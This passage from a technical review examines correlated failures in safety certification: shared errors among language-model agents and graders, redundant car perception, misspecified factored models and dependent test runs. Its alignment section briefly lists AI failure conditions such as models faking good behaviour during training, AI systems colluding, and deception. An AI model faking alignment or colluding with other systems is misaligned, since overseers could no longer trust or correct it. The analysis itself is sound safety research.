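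The evidence on vendors comes mainly from the experiment in which Bhardwaj and colleagues found the correlation of 0.92. One agent handed its work to another on retail and financial tasks, such as calculating an order or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scored each agent against fixed rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from Google. Each pairing completed 6,000 tasks.

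| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (other company) | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

A second agent built on the same model as the first would be nearly useless as a check, because it fails on almost every task that the first agent gets wrong. In a pipeline where both must succeed, however, two such agents do better than they would if their failures were independent. Both succeeded on 59.7 percent of tasks, while the product of their success rates is 38.1 percent.

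Ministral failed much more often than the other models, and the many failures it did not share lower the shared percentage in the last column of the table. This makes a second model from the same company look like a better choice than a model from another company. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Unlike the shared percentage, the odds ratio does not shift just because one agent fails more often overall. It is 784 for the same model, 131 for Ministral and 107 for Gemma. Using a different model clearly lowers the ratio, but the difference between 131 and 107 could be chance. In two other arrangements of agents, changing the company brought no consistent further reduction.

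When one agent hands work to another, they may fail together partly because the first agent's bad output spoils the second's input. To check this, Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran agents side by side, so that none saw another's work. Two agents using the same model still failed together on 83 to 85 percent of the tasks where at least one failed, so errors passed from one agent to the next cannot explain the whole effect, although they may add to it.

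The experiment has other weaknesses. It used small models that failed on roughly 40 percent of tasks, and it tested only one alternative to Mistral Small from the same company and one from another. Both alternatives also differ from Mistral Small in ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one.

A broader comparison also suggests that it matters little whether two models come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On a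 second leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and sharing a company added 2 points.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. On the second leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A developer who picked them as independent checks could not have seen this overlap from the company names.

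### Do better models fail more independently?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlap less with those of other models.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models had missed, so their figure measures how similar the mistakes are, not how many questions both models miss. Nogueira and colleagues counted shared failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched. Strong models could share few failures and still give the same wrong answer in most of them, for instance if each question they miss has one very plausible wrong answer.

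Which quantity matters depends on the system. If three programs give three different wrong answers, no majority forms and the system can raise an alarm. If two of them give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the majority. A filter that only allows or blocks commands can be wrong in only one way on any given command, so two filters that both fail always give the same wrong answer, and only the joint failure rate matters.

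In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 language models answered the same 160 questions incorrectly, out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, the chance of finding even one such question would have been below one in ten million, even if every model had failed on half of the questions. Those models are old by now, but the pattern remains in the Colombian legal questions from October 2026, where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

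Better models reduce joint failures, but multiplying the agents' failure rates can then predict those failures less accurately. Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated their handoff experiment with a much stronger first agent, xAI's Grok 4.5, and kept Mistral Small as the second. Grok failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33. Joint failures fell to 1.7 percent of tasks, from 36.3 percent with two copies of Mistral Small. But if the agents had failed independently, only about two joint failures would be expected. The actual number was 17 times that, compared with 2.5 times the expected number for two copies of Mistral Small. Thirty-three failures is a small sample, and the first agent's errors may have caused some of the second agent's failures.

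Shared mistakes also affect measured failure rates, because many evaluators use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The grader overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, often most for models from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A certificate based on such grades starts with a failure rate that is too low, even before that rate is multiplied by others.

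### Redundant perception in cars

Makers of self-driving cars have a strong reason to want components that fail independently, because they cannot realistically test for fatal errors directly. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates from German traffic statistics that human drivers cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. In the paper's most favourable scenario, a car's perception system is allowed a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 5 billion kilometres. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 15 billion test kilometres without a fatal accident.

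Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued that sensing subsystems with nearly independent errors would cut the amount of test data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much full independence would save. Suppose that a car has $n$ redundant subsystems and fails only if all of them fail, that $p$ is the tolerated failure rate per kilometre, and that $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. Each subsystem then only has to achieve a failure rate of $p^{1/n}$, which takes

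$$N \approx \frac{-\ln(\alpha/n)}{p^{1/n}}$$

test kilometres without a failure. (Dividing α by $n$ keeps the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at α when there are $n$ separate tests.) For two subsystems, each must fail at most about once in 70,000 kilometres, and 260,000 test kilometres per subsystem are enough to show it. The total falls from 15 billion kilometres to about half a million, a saving by a factor of nearly 29,000.

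Gottschalk and colleagues then trained neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks to see whether they fail independently. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and random starting points, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. A training method that penalized shared errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still too correlated to allow the promised reduction in test data.

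With a correlation of 0.60, two subsystems that each fail once in 70,000 kilometres would fail together about once in 118,000 kilometres, more than 40,000 times the tolerated rate. The 0.60 is weak evidence about cars, because it comes from handwritten characters, small photographs and digits viewed from several sides. Real cars can also combine cameras with radar or lidar, which have different weaknesses.

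At these failure rates, a correlation of one in 70,000 between the subsystems' failures is enough to double the joint failure rate. To rule out a higher correlation by test driving, a carmaker would have to show that the two subsystems fail together at most once in 2.5 billion kilometres, which takes about 7.5 billion kilometres without a joint failure. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if the carmaker has some other good reason to believe the errors are nearly independent, such as knowledge of how each sensor fails.

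### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Several AI companies plan to combine safety techniques so that one still works if another fails, an approach called defence in depth. As with any redundant system, this helps only to the extent that the techniques fail on different cases.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend:

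- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with an AI system that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
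- Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens it.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail. Their table gives these answers:

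| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
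| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, the three techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current models, share nearly all of their failure conditions, so using all three may give little more protection than using one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they clearly share is poor generalization to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though it is unclear whether debate works in practice.

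Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual. They ran no experiments, and they call their conclusions exploratory and uncertain. Some of their answers are debatable even by their own account. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as free of the risk that models fake good behaviour, but write in the text that such systems may be prone to deception. They also give no probabilities. Two techniques that share a failure condition may both fail whenever it occurs, in which case multiplying their failure rates would be badly wrong. If each fails only occasionally and on different cases, multiplying could be nearly right.

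## What happens when the environment does not split into the parts the model assumes?

When a model omits interactions between parts of the environment, it has an error that more data cannot remove. An error too small to notice in a single step can still invalidate a certificate that covers a thousand steps. The harm depends mostly on how long the policy runs and whether it visits the states where the model is wrong.

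### What a factored model assumes

A factored MDP describes the state by several variables, such as the temperatures of several rooms, and gives each part of the state its own transition probabilities:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_k\big(s'_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k(s,a)\big).$$

Here $s'_k$ is the next value of part $k$, and $\mathrm{pa}_k(s,a)$ stands for its parents, the few current variables and actions that affect it.

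The formula assumes that each part's next value depends only on its parents, and that the parts' next values are independent of each other given the current state and action. A ventilation duct between two distant rooms breaks the first assumption if the model lists only neighbouring rooms as parents. A power cut that stops every heater in the same minute breaks the second.

In return, the model needs far less data. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the requirement further by letting one observed step update several parts at once. If a system splits into ten equal parts that don't interact, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the tenth root of the number of state-action pairs, which is 10 for ten billion pairs.

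Real systems rarely split cleanly into the parts a model assumes. One of Lu and colleagues' examples is a wind farm with a battery, where the state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge. Their factored model lets the next price depend only on the current price, but in reality the wind also affects the price a little. The model is therefore false, and the question is how much this matters.

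### A bound for models that almost factorize

The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. An engineer who gives a reward of 1 for every safe step can read the value as a discounted count of safe steps.

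Lu and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough samples, the estimated values $\hat Q$ satisfy

$$\max_{s,a}\big|\hat Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\,\Delta_P}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\Delta_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

The ε in this formula is sampling error in the values (earlier it stood for a failure rate), and it shrinks with more data. The other two terms are structural and do not depend on the amount of data. $\Delta_R$ is the largest error from writing the reward as a sum over parts, and $\Delta_P$ measures how far the true transition probabilities are from the product.

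The bound multiplies the reward error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective number of steps, because the error can occur at every step. It multiplies the transition error by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, because the model can predict a wrong next state at every step, and each wrong state can change all the reward that follows, which may be as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The definition of $\Delta_P$ needs a correction. Lu and colleagues define it as the largest gap in the probability of any single next state, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats that definition. However, Lu and colleagues' proof requires the sum of the gaps over all next states. The difference matters most in the large systems that need factorization. Each next state in such a system can be improbable, so the largest gap can be small even when the sum is large.

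Suppose a machine runs only when a switch is on, and the state also includes ten random bits unrelated to the machine. The bits have 1,024 equally likely combinations, so no next state has a probability above 1/1,024, and no gap can exceed 1/1,024. Suppose also that the model ignores the switch and predicts that the machine always runs. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each step on which the machine runs, the model overestimates the discounted return by 99 if the switch is off and stays off. The bound with the printed definition limits the error to less than 10.

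The bound does hold if $\Delta_P$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the switch example, that distance is 1, its maximum.

Even the corrected bound is often useless. With γ = 0.99, $\Delta_P = 0.01$ and $\Delta_R = 0$, the structural term is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{(0.01)^2} = 99,$$

on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. A model that is right about every event to within one percentage point, with unlimited data, comes with a guarantee that rules out almost nothing. The same $\Delta_P$ does much less harm over a shorter horizon:

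| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Structural term for $\Delta_P = 0.01$ | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 999% |

When γ is 0.99, $\Delta_P$ has to be about 0.0001 to keep the term at 1 percent of the scale. An engineer would have to know that the neglected connections do not, in any state, change the probability of any event by more than one in 10,000.

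### Is the typical error as bad as the worst case?

The proof's bound of 99 is about twice as large as necessary, but an error of half the scale is possible. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step until it breaks down for good, which happens with probability 0.01 per step. A model that leaves out breakdowns predicts a value of 100, but the true value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50. No model with $\Delta_P = 0.01$ and a correct reward can do worse at this discount factor, because the model and the real system have at most a 1 percent chance of diverging at each step.

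An error that large requires the model to be wrong at every step, in the same direction, about something that eliminates all future reward. Most neglected connections are less harmful. If wind shifts the electricity price slightly, the battery's best action often stays the same. Total variation distance does not reflect this, because it counts confusing 20.0 degrees with 20.1 as much as confusing 20 with 90. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) relates the loss from using a policy designed for the wrong model to the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the confused states are.

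A false factorization can even help. In the wind-farm problem, Lu and colleagues had 60,000 data points, about a year's worth, for 10,000 state-action pairs, so an unfactored model had only about six observations per pair. Over 3,000 time slots, the factored model's policy had 19.3 percent lower penalty costs than the unfactored model's, presumably because there were enough data to estimate its smaller tables and the connections it ignored were weak.

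A synthetic test used a state with four variables that does not factorize exactly. With few samples, splitting the state into four parts gave the smallest error. With more samples, splitting it into two was better, and with the most, not splitting it was best. A developer who wants a good policy from limited data can therefore reasonably choose a false model. But low average error in an experiment can't justify a certificate, because it doesn't limit how wrong the model is in the states that matter for safety.

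*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) analyses an assumption called locally bounded misspecification, which limits the average error over the states a policy visits instead of the worst-case error. This allows large errors in rarely visited states. However, the average must be small for every possible policy, including policies that nobody has run, so a developer cannot check the assumption from one policy's logs.

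A model's low average error over the states one policy visits does not show that the model is accurate for another policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a learned model that wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a region where all real rewards are negative. The old policy almost never went there, so the mistake barely affected the model's average error. A new policy optimized in the model goes straight to that region. To prevent this, the paper limits how much each update may change the probability of any action, which keeps the new policy close to states for which the model has data.

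### A common shock over many steps

Failure probabilities show how quickly a small error grows, which discounted values hide. Suppose two pumps cool a machine, and each pump stops on 1 percent of steps and restarts on the next. The machine overheats if both stop at once. A factored model with one part per pump puts the probability of overheating at 0.0001 per step.

Now suppose that a dip in the power supply stops both pumps about once in 1,000 steps, and that each pump still stops on 1 percent of steps overall. Both then stop together with probability 0.00109, the same as for the two safeguards with a correlation of 0.1. If the chance of overheating on each step is $q$, the chance of overheating at least once in $N$ steps is $1-(1-q)^N$:

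| Steps | Overheats, according to the factored model | Overheats, with the power dips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.109% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

The model's error is 0.1 percentage points over one step and 57 percentage points over a thousand steps. An engineer who checked each pump's record separately would find the model exactly right.

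The table assumes that shocks on different steps are independent. A run fails if any of its steps fails, like a series system, so dependence between steps makes it safer. If the same joint failures came in bursts of ten consecutive steps, only about 10 percent of 1,000-step runs would contain one. The factored model's 9.5 percent would then be nearly right, but only because the errors from two false assumptions happened to cancel.

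A policy can perform poorly if it ignores a slow variable, such as wear in a bearing, that hardly changes from one step to the next. *Faster Reinforcement Learning by Freezing Slow States* (2023) reports particularly poor results from leaving such variables out. It proposes holding the slow variable fixed for a while during planning, so the policy can still respond to its current level.

### An error floor in learned representations

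Neural networks can learn a factorization instead of getting one from an engineer, but the same problem returns. Wu and Li (2026), in *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the transition probabilities as a sum of products,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \phi_k(s)\,\psi_k(a)\,m_k(s'),$$

in which separate networks process the state, the action and the next state. This does not split the environment into physical parts, because each $\phi_k$ can use every state variable. It assumes that a limited number of shared patterns of motion is enough and that actions only strengthen or weaken them. A walking robot's posture may work like this. The form fits poorly when contact with the ground makes the effect of an action depend on the state in more complicated ways.

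Wu and Li compared this model with one that processes state and action together. If $d_s$ and $d_a$ are the dimensions of the state and the action, and $n$ is the number of observed transitions, their bounds on the squared error behave like

$$\text{separate: } \epsilon_{\mathrm{CP}}^2 + C\,n^{-1/\max(d_s,d_a)}, \qquad \text{joint: } C'\,n^{-1/(d_s+d_a)}.$$

With six state dimensions and three action dimensions, halving the sampling term takes 64 times as much data for the separate model and 512 times as much for the joint one. But the separate model's guarantee also includes $\epsilon_{\mathrm{CP}}^2$, the smallest error that any model of this form can have. This term is zero if the environment has the assumed form. Otherwise, more data does not reduce it, so past some amount of data the joint model has the better guarantee.

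More generally, in misspecified reinforcement learning, the error terms caused by misspecification do not decrease even with infinite data, and existing bounds often multiply them by large factors (Amortila, 2023).

The experiments fit this account, though loosely. On a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, the separate model scored 591 for walking, compared with 394 for the joint model. On a running dog with 38 action dimensions, where ground contact couples state and action more strongly, it scored 538 against 505, a gap well within the variation between training runs. It did about as well as the joint model on five of seven simpler tasks and worse on the other two. These scores all measure average reward, so they show when the assumed form helps learning, but not how large the floor is in any state where a failure would matter.

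### Safe policy improvement with a missing dependency

In safe policy improvement, a false factorization directly undermines a formal guarantee. A developer has a policy in operation, called the baseline, and a fixed set of records from running it. The task is to compute a new policy that is, with high confidence, at most slightly worse than the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) does this by copying the baseline for state-action pairs with too few records and departing from it only for the others.

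*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) extended the method to factored MDPs. In its example, a policy controls the heating in three rooms, and the first room shares a wall only with the second. To predict the first room's next temperature, the algorithm can pool all records in which the first two rooms had given temperatures, whatever the third room's temperature was.

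The saving is easy to calculate. Let η be the permitted error in the transition probabilities, added up over next states. The number of records required is

$$\frac{2}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} \;\text{ per state-action pair}, \qquad \frac{2n^2}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{|Q|\,2^{v}}{\delta} \;\text{ per table entry if factored},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of variables, $v$ is the number of values each can take, and $|Q|$ is the number of entries in all the short tables.

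Suppose the three rooms are in a row, each with ten temperature levels and an on-off heater, and that η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Without factorization, the algorithm needs about 141,000 records for each of 8,000 state-action pairs, or 1.1 billion in total. With factorization, about 32,000 records are enough for each table entry. Each record updates all three rooms' tables, and the largest table has 2,000 entries, so 64 million records are enough if they are spread evenly across the entries, about 18 times fewer than without factorization. Simão and Spaan found savings of up to about a factor of ten in their experiments.

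The algorithm takes as input a list of which variables affect which, and the proof assumes that list is correct. Suppose the list omits a duct between the first and third rooms. The first room stays within its safe range 99 percent of the time when the third is warm, but only half the time when the third is cold. The baseline policy kept the third room warm in 95 percent of the records. Because the list omits the duct, the algorithm pools the warm and cold records and estimates 96.6 percent for both cases. More records would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. A new policy that saves energy by letting the third room cool would then look safe, but the first room would leave its range half the time.

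The missing duct also disables the method's main protection. An unfactored algorithm would count the records with a cold third room separately and, because there are too few, keep the baseline's behaviour there. The factored algorithm counts the pooled records, which are numerous enough for it to depart from the baseline. It can even choose an action that the baseline never took in that state. Simão and Spaan present this as an advantage, which it is when the list of dependencies is right. In a follow-up paper on learning the list from data, *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, they call known structure "a strong assumption that frequently is not satisfied".

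The guarantee is weak in practice even when the structure is right. The permitted loss relative to the baseline is $4\eta V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ minus the model's predicted improvement, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\max}$ is 100, so η = 0.1 makes the first term 4,000. An informative guarantee would require an enormous number of records, so researchers usually set the threshold by hand. The follow-up paper used thresholds of 10 to 100 records.

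Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records differently. Their method requires a list of which transitions share the same unknown probabilities. For example, if a robot on an icy grid slips with the same probability on every square, each slip is evidence about all squares. In two of their five test environments, this pooling made the method more than 100 times as data-efficient.

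In three environments, some of the new policies did worse than the baseline, and pooling also made the drops more severe because one wrong estimate affected many states at once. All the drops stayed within the permitted loss, and the effect largely disappeared in the environment where Engelen and colleagues raised the threshold from 200 records to 1,000. But in these tests the states really did share dynamics as the model assumed, so the wrong estimates came from sampling error. A higher threshold would not correct the estimate for a square that was icier than the rest.

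### Uncertainty sets that are too cautious

Ignoring a connection can also make a certificate too cautious. A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values, and the certificate is the policy's worst performance over the whole set. The set is rectangular if the choice of probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Simão and Spaan's guarantee uses a rectangular set, with a separate error allowance for each state-action pair. Rectangular sets are popular because a computer can find the worst case one state at a time, working backwards from the end.

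The worst cases in different states may be impossible together. Suppose a delivery drone flies east and then back west. On each leg it fails 10 percent of the time in a headwind and never in a tailwind. The wind on each leg blows from the east with the same unknown probability, between 30 and 70 percent. At any probability in that range, the drone fails on at most 9.8 percent of trips, because a wind that makes one leg harder makes the other easier. A rectangular set allows a 70 percent chance of a headwind on each leg, which raises the certified failure rate to 13.5 percent.

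Sampling errors have a similar effect. Suppose a policy passes through 100 states, and separate data in each state give a failure probability of 0.1 percent with a margin of error of 0.1 points. A rectangular set includes the case where all 100 estimates are too low by the full margin, and the failure probabilities then add up to 20 percent. If the errors are statistically independent, most of them cancel, and the total failure probability is unlikely to exceed about 11 percent.

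A factored model and a rectangular set both leave out connections. The factored model excludes every world in which the parts interact, so the certificate may not cover the true world. The rectangular set instead adds worlds, such as one where the wind always blows against the drone. The certificate is still valid if the set of possible probabilities for each state contains the true ones, even though it also covers impossible worlds.

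Keeping the connection makes the certificate tighter but brings back the risk that the connection is false. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* keeps it by assuming that the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of components and putting the uncertainty on the shared weights, so one set of weights has to fit every state. Engelen and colleagues instead suggest replacing their shared probabilities with separate intervals. They leave open whether the faster calculation would be worth the more conservative result.

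## What happens when test runs are dependent or unlike deployment?

Dependent test runs contain less information than the same number of independent runs, so a bound that treats them as independent is too low. If the runs are also unlike deployment, the bound applies to the wrong conditions, and more runs of the same kind don't help. With some methods, the certificate weakens gradually as the data drift, while with others a single bad record can make it fail.

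### A safety test on held-out data

A Seldonian algorithm returns a new policy only if a statistical test indicates that the policy is safe. (The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.) Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to language models. It works as follows:

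1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Choose a candidate policy using only the training part.
3. Compute an upper bound on the candidate's average harm using only the test part. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a developer who compares many candidates on the same data tends to pick one that did well on them by luck. The test part did not influence the choice, so it gives an unbiased estimate as long as the developer uses it only once.

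For language models, a reward model scores how helpful each answer is and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both learn from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In step 2, the developer trains the language model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost below the limit, which makes it more likely to pass step 3. The bound in step 3 is

$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

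where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of $n$ answers. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and large $n$. Suppose 4,000 answers have an average cost of −0.4 with a standard deviation of 10. The bound is then −0.2, and the model passes if the limit is 0.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This is weak confirmation, because 30 trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate, barely below the 10 percent maximum that δ promises.

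The proof assumes that the costs are independent, that their average is roughly normally distributed, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to get around the model's safeguards.

Another problem is that the comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so a cost model that added 5 to every answer's cost would fit them equally well. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers. Even with an average below zero, a few answers could be extremely harmful.

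### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on past cases to bound its error on the next one. Suppose a model predicts a car's braking distance, and its developer has 99 measured cases that the model wasn't trained on. The developer calculates the size of the error on each case and takes the 90th smallest. The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus that error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the actual braking distance is within the interval at least 90 percent of the time. In general, for coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ cases, the developer takes the error with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.

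This argument requires the data, including the new case, to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data. The argument still holds if the model is bad, but the intervals will be wide.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used the method to tune warning systems for drivers and robots. Suppose a simulator gives each traffic situation a safety score, and the developer has 30 situations that turned out to be dangerous. If the system warns whenever the score is at or below the highest of those 30, it misses a new danger only if that danger scores higher than all 30. The chance of this is at most 1 in 31, or 3.2 percent.

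The 3.2 percent is an average over all the sets of 30 situations the developer might have collected, so it isn't a tighter version of the 9.5 percent bound for 30 trials without a failure. A particular system has a 37 percent chance of a miss rate above 3.2 percent and a 5 percent chance of one above 9.5 percent. A conformal guarantee of this kind has no separate confidence level δ, so it can't be compared directly with a certificate that has one.

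The guarantee also applies to each new case separately. Each moment in a drive is exchangeable with the developer's data, but moments from the same drive depend on each other. If each of 1,000 cars meets one danger a day, a 3 percent miss rate could mean about 30 misses every day, or 1,000 misses on three days in a hundred and none on the others. The difference matters little to one driver but a lot to the company that runs the fleet. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated in two real driving datasets, which is reassuring about ordinary traffic. But a faulty software update could still make every car fail to give its warning on the same day.

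### How many independent runs are dependent runs worth?

Test runs often come in clusters, such as runs of the same scenario or prompts from the same user. Suppose that $n$ runs form clusters of $m$ runs each, and that any two runs in a cluster have correlation ρ. Each run then has $m-1$ correlated companions, which multiplies the variance of the overall average by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The runs are worth as much as

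$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. This number is called the effective sample size.

The laboratory that replayed 30 situations a hundred times each had a policy that always reacted the same way, so ρ was 1. If the policy or the simulator is partly random, ρ is lower:

| Correlation within a situation | Effective number of runs | Bound after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
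| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A correlation of 0.01 between replays of the same situation is hard to notice, but it halves the effective number of independent runs because each run is correlated with 99 others. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million replays of each situation would be equivalent to only about 300 independent runs, so the laboratory needs new situations rather than more replays.

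Clustering can also reverse the result of a Seldonian test. If the 4,000 answers in the example above went to 200 users with 20 prompts each, and costs for the same user had a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would be about 597. The upper bound would rise from −0.2 to 0.1, and the model would fail the test.

The formula is exact for the variance of an average. For a record without failures, it gives a bound close to the worst case, in which failures come in bunches and most clusters have none. As with redundant components, the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often many runs succeed together. The same correlation of 0.1 could arise if runs in the same cluster always share an outcome in a tenth of the clusters and are independent in the rest. In that case, 3,000 clean runs would support a bound of 0.11 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

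An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a clean record either, because the outcomes don't vary. The evaluator has to estimate it from something that does vary, such as how close each run came to failing, or assume a value.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

An evaluator who isn't sure whether the tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022) did this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a model with two unknowns, the failure probability $x$ and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals $x$. If λ is 1, either every test succeeds or every test fails, so a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has almost a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, however many are run.

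Salako and Zhao considered a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B used for a backup safety system. Their hypothetical assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and believes there is a 5 percent chance that the test outcomes are positively correlated. They then calculated the lowest confidence in the target that is consistent with those beliefs. As tests without failures accumulated, this confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. An assessor who assumed the tests were independent would have become almost certain that the system met the target.

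A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose an assessor considers only three possibilities:

- The system fails once in 20,000 demands and the tests are independent (95 percent).
- The system fails once in 1,000 demands and the tests are independent (4 percent).
- The system fails once in 1,000 demands and all tests have the same outcome (1 percent).

| Clean tests | Confidence that the target is met | The same, if the third possibility is ruled out |
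|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 98.6% | more than 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 89% | more than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 39% | more than 99.9% |
| 200,000 | 0.4% | more than 99.9% |

Even the good system would fail about five times in 100,000 independent tests. A clean record that long is therefore suspicious, and the assessor should consider whether the tests are too easy or whether the program that checks the results is missing failures.

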